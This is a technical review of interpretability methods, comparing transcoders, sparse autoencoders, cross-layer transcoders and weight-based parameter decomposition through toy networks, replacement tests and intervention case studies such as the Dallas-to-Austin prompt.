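A better test is to break the link between two layers in the original model. The behaviour should stop if the later layer transforms an intermediate result, but persist if that layer only amplifies a feature. This test is easy to run in the XOR network, where every value has its own direction, but much harder in a model with superposition.

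The study's most detailed case is the MIT software licence, which Gemma 2 2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, one group of features promoted any form of the word, such as "sold" or "selling". Another group was active on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted such verbs in general. Together they brought the probability of "sell" close to 100%. On this account, much of the prediction comes from general knowledge of grammar, with a correction from memorised details of the licence.

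The CLT graph suggested that the model looks the answer up. The graph had a feature for "sell" and one active at the commas in this particular list, but these connected mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that represented individual tokens or were always active. The researchers found no counterpart to the present-tense features.

They then tested those features outside the licence. The features were active as expected on 11 of 20 new prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering against them changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had made up.

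*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes its evidence from real models as preliminary. The researchers acknowledge that the model might really use a shallow lookup table for the licence, as the CLT suggests, in which case the intermediate steps shown by the per-layer transcoders would be artifacts.

The steering result makes this less likely, because the original model responds to the direction as the per-layer account predicts. The result doesn't prove that the model relies on that direction when it recites the licence. One reader thought the case might show only that this CLT had missed a feature. The researchers answered that their theory predicts such omissions in the middle layers. To show that the penalty is responsible, they would need more cases, or a CLT trained with a different penalty that recovers the missing features.

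### Recovering mechanisms from the weights

The tests of parameter decomposition mostly use trained networks, so their "known" mechanisms are partly presumed. One is the toy model of superposition, which squeezes a sparse input through a narrow layer and reconstructs it:

$$\hat x=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

Each column of $W$ stores one input feature. When that feature is absent, removing its column should hardly affect the output. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* therefore takes the expected mechanisms to be rank-one matrices that each contain a single column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could not find them all, because it gives at most two pieces when there are five features in two dimensions.

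Two scores measure how well a method recovers the columns. One is the cosine similarity between each true column and its best match, and the other is the ratio of their lengths. Perfect recovery gives 1 on both.

| Network | Method | Cosine similarity | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | APD | 0.998 | 0.893 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | APD | 0.996 | 0.935 |
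| 40 features in 10 dimensions | SPD | 1.000 | 1.010 |

Both methods found the right directions, and SPD largely avoided APD's shrinkage. APD was also fragile on the smaller network, where it worked only after a change in how it calculated importance.

An SAE trained on the narrow layer could in principle find the same five directions, so this test doesn't show that analyzing weights reveals anything extra. Bushnaq and colleagues distinguished the approaches better by inserting a two-dimensional identity matrix, which copies its input unchanged, into the middle of the network. A transcoder for that step can lower its L0 by having one feature per input, and with a larger dictionary it can split those features further. SPD found exactly two subcomponents for the identity matrix, however many it had available, while APD failed on this network.

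The requirement that the pieces add up to the weights explains the difference. Suppose the five stored directions $w_c$ have length 1 and form a regular pentagon. Then

$$I=\tfrac25\sum_{c=1}^{5}w_cw_c^\top$$

On the input $w_1$, the first of these pieces outputs only $0.4\,w_1$, so the network needs other pieces as well. Splitting the matrix by feature therefore doesn't reduce the number of pieces needed. A transcoder doesn't have this constraint, so one of its features can write $w_1$ at full strength.

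The next toy model has 50 neurons and is trained to output $x_i+\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each of 100 sparse inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* calls this compressed computation. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component was spread over several neurons. When the researchers removed half of all components but kept those for the active inputs, the output barely changed, but the error rose sharply when the removed half included the components for the active inputs. Some components also computed part of the function for another input.

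Like APD, SPD split the input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one per input. But APD had also split the output matrix into 100, whereas SPD found 50 subcomponents that were always used together, which amounts to a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues hadn't known which answer to expect, but concluded that APD's was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen. SPD also gave roughly one piece per input when they set its importance penalty too high, although the high reconstruction error showed that there was a problem. They therefore relied partly on SPD, the method they were testing, to decide the correct answer for this matrix.

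SPD also works on this task when the neurons are divided between layers. With 25 neurons in each of two layers, it again found 100 input mechanisms, now spread over both layers, and one output block. It also worked on a network with three layers of 17 neurons and 102 inputs, which APD had difficulty with. These results varied with the random starting point. The researchers used the expected answer to group the subcomponents, which they couldn't do for a language model.

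### Does the compressed-computation network compute in superposition?

A network computes in superposition if it uses shared neurons to compute more nonlinear functions than it has neurons. The 50-neuron network seemed to do this because its error was lower than if it had computed 50 functions perfectly and ignored the other 50. An ignored function has an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is active, so ignoring half the functions gives an average of 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* still used a separate name for what the network does because its authors suspected that it might not be true computation in superposition.

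The doubt was justified. As Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, point out, the network encodes each input as a random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions overlap slightly, so reading an input back picks up a little of the others. If $W_E$ is the matrix that encodes the inputs, the stream alone returns $W_E^\top W_E\,x$ instead of $x$. The MLP's target is therefore

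$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+Mx,\qquad M=I-W_E^\top W_E$$

The MLP can lower its error by correcting for the mixing term $Mx$, without computing any more ReLUs. Bhagat and colleagues found that the advantage disappeared when they set $M$ to zero and grew with the size of $M$ up to a point. When they trained a network with $M$ and then fine-tuned it without $M$, its error immediately returned to that of the obvious alternative. They did not fully explain the trained network, but these experiments are strong evidence that it was exploiting the mixing term.

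This doesn't make the APD and SPD components false, since each input does use its own column of the effective input matrix, whatever the network computes with it. But both decompositions looked like the expected picture of 100 functions sharing 50 neurons, and neither revealed the mixing, which Bhagat and colleagues found by changing the training target.

A bound in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* suggests why squared error doesn't reward sharing. If 100 independent features of equal variance pass through 50 dimensions and a linear map reads them out, the total squared error is at least the variance of 50 features. Dropping 50 of the features achieves this minimum. The bound doesn't cover networks with ReLUs, but the networks trained without $M$ behaved the same way.

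Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual stream and trained the network on the fourth power of the error. One error of 1 and four errors of 0.5 have the same sum of squares, but the sums of their fourth powers are 1 and 0.25. The new loss therefore penalises large errors on half the functions more than small errors on all of them. The network learned all 100 functions about equally well, and its loss was about 28 times lower than that of a network that ignores half of them.

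The network's algorithm is fairly clear. Each input activates a "codeword" of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output matrix approximately inverts the input matrix. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activations onto the codeword of a second input, with the same number of neurons, the largest output switched to the second input every time. Given the codewords, three numbers were enough to build a network whose loss was only 13% higher than the trained network's.

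In *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) provide independent evidence that the loss matters. They trained 400 small networks and measured how much interference remained when the best linear map read out each feature. With squared error, the interference was 19 to 32 times the theoretical minimum. With fourth-power error, it was within 0.02% of the minimum. Random directions come about as close to the minimum, so low interference isn't by itself evidence that a network has learned a clever arrangement.

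Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plan to use their network to test APD and SPD. That would be a better test than the original, because they worked out the network's algorithm without using either method.

### How far the results carry over

The XOR experiment shows that perfect reconstruction with few active features doesn't guarantee that a CLT follows the model's steps. But a lookup table is unusually easy to build for this toy network, which has only 16 possible inputs, because the CLT had 32 features per layer. With ten XORs instead of two, a lookup table would need 1,024 features to recognise the inputs that make the output true, while the two-step circuit would need 21 neurons. A language model may offer fewer opportunities for complete lookup tables, though common phrases and memorised texts could still provide some.

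Parameter decomposition should not be able to skip the second step in the XOR network, because its pieces run through the original neurons and nothing else can supply the answer if the layer-1 weights are missing. It is more vulnerable to repeated data. In the absolute-value layer, the weights for the first three positive neurons form an identity matrix. This matrix can be split into three pieces that each read one coordinate, or into one piece that reads $p$ and two that read perpendicular directions. On $p$, the first split needs three pieces and the second needs one, so enough repetition of $p$ would favour the second. The pieces would still add up to the true weights, but they would not show that the three neurons work independently.

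Success on these networks is also limited evidence about language models, because most of the expected mechanisms each correspond to a single input, and the inputs vary independently. Even the network with codewords has one codeword per input. A language model has no such list of inputs to guide the search. A harder test would use a network whose mechanisms combine inputs and are active on some of the same examples.

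## Replacement tests: how much behaviour survives substitution

If a method has found the parts a model uses, the model should make nearly the same predictions with only those parts. To test this, researchers replace part of a trained model with the method's approximation of it, run the result on ordinary text and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. They don't need to know the model's algorithm, so they can run this test on any model.

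The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\log q(t)$, where $q(t)$ is the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. If a substitution raises the loss by 0.1, the geometric mean of this probability falls by about 10%. A rise of 0.4 lowers it by a third. Approximations have to be compared at equal sparsity, because one that uses more units per token will usually have a lower loss.

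An account that scores poorly is incomplete or contains spurious parts, although it may still describe some mechanisms correctly. An account can also score well without being faithful, because the test checks only its outputs on particular texts. The CLT for the XOR network got its outputs right by the wrong steps. Ameisen and colleagues point out that even a CLT with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the model's and fail on unfamiliar text.

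### Transcoders against SAEs

Substituting an SAE is an easier test than substituting a transcoder. An SAE for an MLP's output needs the MLP to keep running, because it takes the true output and returns an approximation of it. A transcoder replaces the MLP and never receives the true output, so the same score is a stronger result for a transcoder than for an SAE.

Dunefsky and colleagues compared transcoders with SAEs in 2024 on GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They replaced one MLP and measured the loss on 3.2 million tokens of web text. They also measured the loss with the MLP's output fixed at its average, because removing one MLP may barely raise the loss, in which case even a bad replacement could look good. Transcoders matched or beat SAEs on all three models, and the gap seemed to widen with model size. But the researchers chose the learning rate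 by testing it on transcoders and used the same rate for SAEs, so better-tuned SAEs might have caught up.

The next comparison was less favourable to ordinary transcoders. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, proposed the skip transcoder, which *Gemma Scope 2* later used. They argued that a transcoder needs the extra linear path because an MLP applies a linear map of fairly high rank to inputs that activate the same neurons, while an ordinary transcoder with 32 active features can only apply a map of rank at most 32. The table gives the percentage rise in loss after each substitution.

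| Model | Active features | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 32 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 0.49 | Not tested | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 1.50 | Not tested | 1.00 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 1.60 | Not tested | 0.53 |

Skip transcoders did best every time, while ordinary transcoders did worse than SAEs on the one model where Paulo and colleagues tried them. The second result is doubtful because the ordinary transcoder did worse with 64 active features than with 32, which suggests that something went wrong in training.

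The success of skip transcoders is also hard to attribute to their features. In Pythia-160M, the linear path is a matrix of about 590,000 weights that is used on every token but isn't included in the count of active features. An SAE can't benefit from such a path, because it would simply copy the activation from input to output. Paulo and colleagues suggest comparing the path with a linear approximation of the MLP, which would show how much of the MLP's computation the path reproduces by itself.

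The most closely matched comparison of transcoders and SAEs is in *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026). It studied FLUX.1, a diffusion model that turns noise into a picture over several steps and processes text and image in separate streams. Mazur et al. trained transcoders and SAEs with the same architecture and training set-up for both streams at three depths. In all six cases, transcoders had similar or slightly lower error than SAEs at the same sparsity. The study tested only reconstruction, because it compared each approximation with the MLP's true output and not with the final picture.

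Other design choices can matter more than whether the dictionary is an SAE or a transcoder. In this experiment, both kinds received the current denoising step number. Without it, transcoders for the text stream had twice the error or needed several times as many features.

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) found a much larger gap in a model they had built to be interpretable. Their five-layer language model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP but keeps only the eight most active for each token. They trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time. The transcoder's normalised error was 0.01 and the SAE's was 0.038.

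One likely reason is that the SAE has to recover which eight neurons were active from their combined output of 256 numbers, whereas the transcoder receives the input that activated them. The transcoder also had an unusual advantage because this MLP has almost exactly the same form. Ordinary MLPs don't, so the gap for them is probably smaller.

Korznikov and colleagues also compared the direction each neuron writes with the closest direction in each dictionary. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, compared with roughly 0.24 for random directions. The transcoder stayed ahead when they changed the sparsity or the type of dictionary. But even with the right form, the right number of features and an error of 0.01, it recovered the neurons' directions only approximately, so low error doesn't guarantee that a dictionary has found the right units.

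Few studies compare SAEs directly with cross-layer or weight-based methods. The experiments on factorised crosscoders described earlier included SAEs, but scored features by how well they classified texts. The main replacement tests of CLTs and VPD use transcoders as the baseline. Even if transcoders match SAEs and CLTs beat transcoders, this is only weak evidence that CLTs beat SAEs, because the studies used different models, measures and levels of sparsity.

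### Cross-layer transcoders against simpler replacements

Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP in their 18-layer model at once and left attention running normally. Their largest CLT, with 10 million features, gave the same most likely token as the original model on 50% of prompts. They tested only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easy cases, so the CLT would presumably agree more often on ordinary text.

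The CLT's average reconstruction error was only about 11.5%, with 88 features active per token. The outputs diverged so often partly because errors build up across layers: each layer's features read a stream that already contains the errors of earlier layers, and the CLT was not trained on such streams. For the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7%, with 235 features active per token.

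Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) matched the original model's top token more often than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. Both did much better than a simple baseline that kept the model's own neurons but set those below a threshold to zero. However, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that neurons can match outputs better than transcoders after a small trained correction.

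A less strict test keeps the error terms described earlier, which add back whatever a dictionary (an SAE or a transcoder) fails to reconstruct. Researchers can then measure how much of the output depends on features and how much on errors. Nobody can interpret the errors, which may contain features the dictionary has not learned.

Ameisen and colleagues used two scores for this. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to a graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than from errors, with more weight on influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that runs all the way from the input tokens through features. For one representative pair of graphs, the scores were:

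| Method | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two methods account for almost the same share of each node's inputs, but the CLT does much better on complete paths. Path length can explain most of this. If a share $c$ of the influence at each step comes from sources other than errors, a path of $n$ steps keeps about $c^n$. Using the average path lengths from the capital-city analogy, 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders, gives

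$$0.80^{2.3}\approx0.60,\qquad 0.78^{3.7}\approx0.40$$

The lengths and scores come from different prompts, so the close agreement is partly luck. But the calculation shows that a CLT can raise its replacement score just by shortening paths. The score would rise in the same way if the CLT skipped a step that the model really takes, so we can't tell from the score whether it skipped one.

Error terms can also hide an entire mechanism. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled letters, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had activated the refusal features. In the diffusion model, Mazur and colleagues found that features supplied 84% of the input to the text features they examined but only 46% of the input to the image features. Errors supplied another 30% of the input to the image features, though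 this includes influences that their search had no time to trace.

The advantage of CLTs over per-layer transcoders doesn't seem to carry over to vision. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues, 2026) tested both on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the class name whose vector is closest to the image's. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly after substitution at every token.

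| Dataset | MLPs replaced | Original | Per-layer | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Last five | 61.65 | 61.10 | 62.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | All twelve | 61.65 | 53.89 | 51.12 |
| COCO | Last five | 43.12 | 42.96 | 43.10 |
| COCO | All twelve | 43.12 | 39.54 | 39.12 |
| ImageNet-100 | Last five | 80.42 | 80.02 | 80.44 |
| ImageNet-100 | All twelve | 80.42 | 70.10 | 68.90 |

CLTs did slightly better than the other method when only the later MLPs were replaced, and slightly worse when all of them were. When Chatzoudis and colleagues made the substitution only at the token that summarises the image, accuracy hardly changed with either method, even across all twelve layers. This test is much easier because the image's patch tokens still pass through the original MLPs.

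Classification accuracy is also a lenient measure, because many changes to the model's output leave the top class the same. With the CLT in its last five layers, the model classified more CIFAR-100 images correctly than the original did. A faithful replacement would make the same mistakes as the original, so this improvement isn't a sign of faithfulness.

### Parameter decomposition against transcoders

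Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on their four-layer language model by replacing all four MLPs and comparing the rise in loss with that for per-layer transcoders and CLTs. It isn't obvious how to compare their sparsity, because VPD splits each MLP into two matrices and a CLT feature may write to all four MLPs. They therefore counted active units in three ways. For illustration, suppose that 16 subcomponents are active in each matrix, or 16 features in each layer:

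| Average count | VPD | Per-layer transcoder | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active units per matrix or layer | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Active units per MLP output | 32 | 16 | 40 |
| Weights in the active units, per MLP | 122,880 | 24,576 | 43,008 |

Counting by weights disadvantages VPD far more than the other counts do, because each subcomponent has to connect the residual stream to the wide hidden layer. VPD still raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder at the same sparsity, with every way of counting.

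However, the comparison favoured VPD in another respect, because VPD learns to match the model's final output, which the test measures, while transcoders normally learn to match the output of each MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore trained new transcoders to match the final output as well. They trained some on clean inputs, meaning the residual stream as the original model computes it, and others on a stream that contained the errors of earlier replacements. The table gives the rise in loss when they tested each kind on both types of input.

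| Method | Clean inputs in the test | Accumulated errors in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with accumulated errors | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's advantage disappeared when the transcoders' training matched the test. With clean inputs and 16 active features, for instance, per-layer transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23 and VPD raised it by about 0.42. But the transcoders failed badly under the other condition. A loss increase of 3 cuts the typical probability of the correct token to a twentieth of its original value.

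An exact copy of each MLP would do about equally well in both tests. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors instead of imitating the MLPs. This is good evidence that transcoders trained on the final output can score very well without imitating the MLPs, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary transcoders. Transcoders trained one layer at a time, also on the final output, were more robust, raising the loss by 0.13–0.19 when inserted singly and by 0.56–0.99 when all four were in place.

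VPD's stability also comes partly from its training, which removes random sets of subcomponents from random matrices and so includes situations like those in both tests. Training transcoders on a mixture of clean and altered inputs would make the comparison fairer. VPD's subcomponents always run through the model's own nonlinearities, which is one advantage that doesn't depend on this training.

### How much of the model the important subcomponents recover

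The tests against transcoders covered only the MLPs. Bushnaq and colleagues also ran the model with all 24 attention and MLP matrices in decomposed form, without the remainder that makes the pieces sum exactly to the weights. They reported the resulting loss and the share of its training compute that the original model had used when it first reached that loss.

| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Compute recovered |
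|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, fully on | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 11.8% matters most for explaining the model with a small set of parts, because that row uses only the about 205 subcomponents that VPD marks as needed at each position. With random masks, the other subcomponents are still active at half strength on average. They evidently help, since removing them raises the loss from 2.84 to 2.94.

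These results look worse when measured by compute recovered than by loss. A model improves very slowly late in training, so a rise of just 0.01 in the loss is equivalent to losing more than a sixth of the compute. Compute recovered also allows a rough comparison with an SAE. The 16-million-feature SAE for GPT-4 mentioned earlier recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer's activations, while VPD recovers 8–27% with the whole model decomposed. Bushnaq and colleagues consider this favourable to VPD but warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently. The models also differ enormously in size, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about which method is better.

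None of these rows covers the worst case. The model could still write partly sensible text after 20 steps of the search for damaging masks described earlier, but by step 160 its predictions were worse than uniform guessing. Including such a search in training helps. An otherwise identical decomposition trained without it had a higher loss, especially when the masks removed nearly all of the unneeded subcomponents.

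This collapse doesn't show that VPD is less faithful than a transcoder, because transcoders can't fail the same test. An inactive transcoder feature contributes exactly zero, so removing it changes nothing. The subcomponents that VPD marks as unneeded are real weights, and many of them still contribute to the activations. The closest equivalent in a transcoder is its error term, which a full replacement model leaves out.

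## Intervention tests: whether the accounts predict the effects of changes

An account of how a model works should also predict what happens when somebody changes the model. Checking that outputs match can't test this. The local replacement model behind an attribution graph matches the original exactly on its own prompt because error terms correct any difference, but the two may differ once a researcher removes a feature. In the disagreement over the MIT licence, for instance, steering provided evidence that output matching could not.

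More than one account can correctly predict the effect of a change. Suppose in one account feature A activates feature B, which activates feature C. In another, A activates B and C separately, and B has no effect on C. Removing A lowers both B and C in either case. To tell the accounts apart, a researcher has to remove B, or hold B at its original value while removing A. Each further test rules out more accounts, but a model has too many combinations of features to test them all.

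### Removing a feature that writes to many layers

Removing a cross-layer transcoder feature is not straightforward, because subtracting its contribution at every layer it writes to while the model runs can count the same effect twice. Suppose a feature writes one unit at layer 2 and one at layer 3, and the original model produces the second unit only because of the first. Subtracting the unit at layer 2 already stops layer 3 from producing its own, so subtracting another at layer 3 leaves −1 instead of 0.

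Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with "constrained patching". They first compute the changed MLP outputs for all layers up to a chosen one, then hold the MLPs at those values and let the later layers run normally. They also keep the attention patterns from the original run, so the tests can't show how a change would affect those patterns.

Part of the result is then guaranteed, because within the layers that the researchers hold fixed, one feature affects another through the same weights that gave the edge in the graph. If feature A activates B, B activates C, and C promotes a word, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically. Only the effects on C and on the word test the graph. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output.

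### How well attribution graphs predict ablations

Ameisen and colleagues built graphs for 20 prompts, removed each feature in turn, and used the KL divergence to measure how far each removal shifted the model's output. A feature's total influence in the graph, along paths of any length, predicted this shift better than its direct edge to the output did. The direct edge predicted it better than the feature's activation did. The longer paths in the graphs therefore contain information about the original model.

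They then looked at pairs of features, comparing the first feature's influence on the second in the graph with the relative change in the second when they removed the first. The Spearman correlation was 0.72. This measure compares only rankings, so predicted effects of 1, 2 and 3 would correlate perfectly with true effects of 1, 2 and 300. They also ignored whether an effect was positive or negative. The result is good evidence that the graphs separate strong influences from weak ones, but it gives little information about the sizes of the effects. Each removal also covered three layers, so some pairs probably included direct effects that the method guarantees. A correlation for knock-on effects alone would be a stricter test.

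The broadest test compared the whole local replacement model with the original model. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed both in the same way, for example by changing a feature in layer 5, and measured how the activations changed. One layer later, the vectors of changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4.

These two numbers fit together in an informative way. Let $d$ be the true change, $p$ the predicted one and $c$ the cosine similarity between them. Even the best rescaling of $p$ leaves an error of

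$$\min_s\frac{\|d-s\,p\|_2^2}{\|d\|_2^2}=1-c^2$$

which is 0.36 when $c=0.8$. The measured error is only slightly higher. One layer on, then, the replacement model gets the size of the change roughly right, and most of its error is in the direction.

The errors compound over later layers. The predicted direction gets gradually worse, while the predicted size can become very inaccurate. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model treats the normalisation denominators as constants. In the original model, a larger disturbance also increases the denominator, which limits the disturbance's effect.

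In the replacement tests, larger CLTs matched the original model's outputs more often than smaller ones, but they predicted the effects of disturbances slightly less well and made larger errors about the size of those effects. CLTs also had much higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders, but the two predicted the direction of a change about equally well. Per-layer transcoders even had a lower squared error one layer after the disturbance, though in the largest ones the error then grew slightly faster. At least in this 18-layer model, an account that reproduced more of the model's behaviour wasn't clearly better at predicting how the model responds to changes.

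The case studies built on these graphs report more success, partly because their tests are less demanding. They usually change a whole group of features, check only whether other groups rise or fall, and use the range of layers where the effect is largest. Setting features to zero often doesn't change the output, so researchers push them to negative values. In the acronym example, reversing the features for "say A in the second position" had only a minor effect, but the effect became clear when Ameisen and colleagues set them to −5 times their original value. They think such large pushes are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism.

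A striking result can also suggest the wrong explanation. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, correctly completes "36+59=" with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself and kept the original tens digit. If that explanation were right, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The tests therefore don't support the idea that the model adds the remaining digit to itself. They do support a separate pathway for the last digit, since the features for the rough size of the sum stayed mostly intact.

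### Finding a state capital in two steps

The best-known case study also used Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. Or its training data might have included so many similar sentences that it links Dallas directly to Austin.

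The graph for this prompt was traced with a CLT, and its features were grouped by hand. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features then both promote "Austin". The graph also has a direct path from Dallas to "Austin", so the model seems to use this path and the one through Texas at once.

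Lindsey and colleagues fixed the groups and labels before measuring the effects of any interventions. Suppressing the Dallas features lowered the Texas features and the features for saying "Austin", but hardly affected those for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for the word "capital" lowered the features for naming a capital but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model produced words that weren't capitals.

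In the most specific test, the researchers swapped one state for another. They identified a group of features for California using a matching prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones on the Dallas prompt, the model answered "Sacramento". Damaging an important part of the model could easily stop it from saying "Austin", but would be unlikely to make it name the capital of the swapped-in state. Similar swaps worked with other places, though places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention, so the mechanism may be partly specific to states.

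The swap shows that the model can find a capital from its representation of a state, but not how much of the original answer came through Texas and how much through the shortcut. One could measure this by replacing Dallas with a city in another state while holding the Texas features at their original values. Any change in the answer would then have to come through other routes.

A single-layer dictionary, such as an SAE in a middle layer, could well have contained features for Texas and California too, and swapping them might also have produced "Sacramento". But the SAE alone would not have shown that Dallas activated Texas, that "capital" worked through a separate path, or that there was a shortcut. Researchers can connect SAE features at different layers with further experiments. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, note that removing features one at a time requires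 a run of the model for each, while gradient estimates are faster but less accurate. The Dallas study is therefore good evidence that transcoders help people find connections, but not that SAEs miss the intermediate step, because Lindsey and colleagues didn't test SAEs on it.

Lindsey and colleagues also tested where a computation happens. Asked for a rhyming couplet, the model followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. When they suppressed those features and activated one for "green", the probability of the final word changed, but only if they did this at the line break. This supports the claim that the model had planned the rhyme. They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or the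 CLT may have lacked the right features.

Lindsey and colleagues selected both examples from their successes. They report that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their work dates from March 2025, and Claude 3.5 Haiku, from October 2024, is old by current standards. Much of the follow-up work has used smaller open models. The largest in the studies discussed here, including the Qwen-3 models in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, have 14 billion parameters.

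### Replications and where they diverged

The main open-source version of the method is only partly independent of the original. According to Anthropic, two participants in its fellowship programme developed it, with Ameisen and Lindsey as mentors. Both mentors are co-authors of *circuit-tracer*. The software lets outsiders build a graph for an open model and test the graph by changing features. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, hosts a graph of the Dallas prompt for Google's Gemma 2 2B, built from per-layer transcoders. The research organisation EleutherAI released separate software, and the interpretability company Goodfire wrote its own.

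Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce a joint report by researchers from several of these groups. In it, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen write that the replications reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs generally made sense, but some parts were uninterpretable and others were missing. In many cases, error terms contributed so much that nobody could trace the important paths.

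The report also describes a more basic problem: transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometric operations. Attribution graphs for addition instead show many separate features, each for a particular combination of inputs, such as one number ending in 6 and another in 9. Ameisen and colleagues see these features as more and less precise versions of the same method. Both descriptions may correctly predict what happens on a given sum, but a graph for 57+39 records the steps for only that sum, while the helix would explain how the model adds any two numbers.

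The joint report also describes training transcoders to match the final output more closely. For one set of skip transcoders on GPT-2, this reduced the KL divergence with the original model from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. Matching the output more closely again did not give a more complete account of the steps, although a different balance between the two training goals might have done better.

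In GPT-2 small, graphs can be compared with a mechanism that researchers had already studied in detail. Given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model has to continue with a later year. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones. Dunefsky and colleagues later analysed the same task with per-layer transcoders.

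Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a CLT with about 590,000 features. The relevant features were less tidy than the neurons. One of the most influential promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it could promote 62 even when the war had started in 1790. Another contributed only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. Other features promoted even numbers after odd years or multiples of five, and one favoured smaller numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

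The narrow features look like entries in a lookup table, which would fit CLTs' tendency to replace a general computation with special cases. But Goodfire chose all the features from the single prompt about 1711, which would favour features specific to years near 11. Choosing features from many prompts might reduce this bias. Goodfire also calculated each feature's contribution to the output without changing anything in GPT-2. The results therefore show that the CLT and the neurons give different descriptions, but not which description better predicts how the model responds to a change.

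### When a small set of subcomponents is enough

Bushnaq and colleagues tested their weight-based account by keeping a small set of subcomponents and removing the rest. Their four-layer model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". They searched twice for the subcomponents needed for this prediction, once by removing everything else completely and once by looking for the most damaging partial removals.

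| Subcomponents kept | Probability of "her" with the rest removed | Under damaging partial removals |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the six subcomponents carry information about gender from "princess" to the next word, and the other two respond to the verb and promote a pronoun. The six also work when "lady" replaces "princess". But the explanation fails when other subcomponents remain partly active, because it omits the parts of the model that suppress competing predictions. Anyone who had tested the six only by removing everything else would probably have accepted the explanation.

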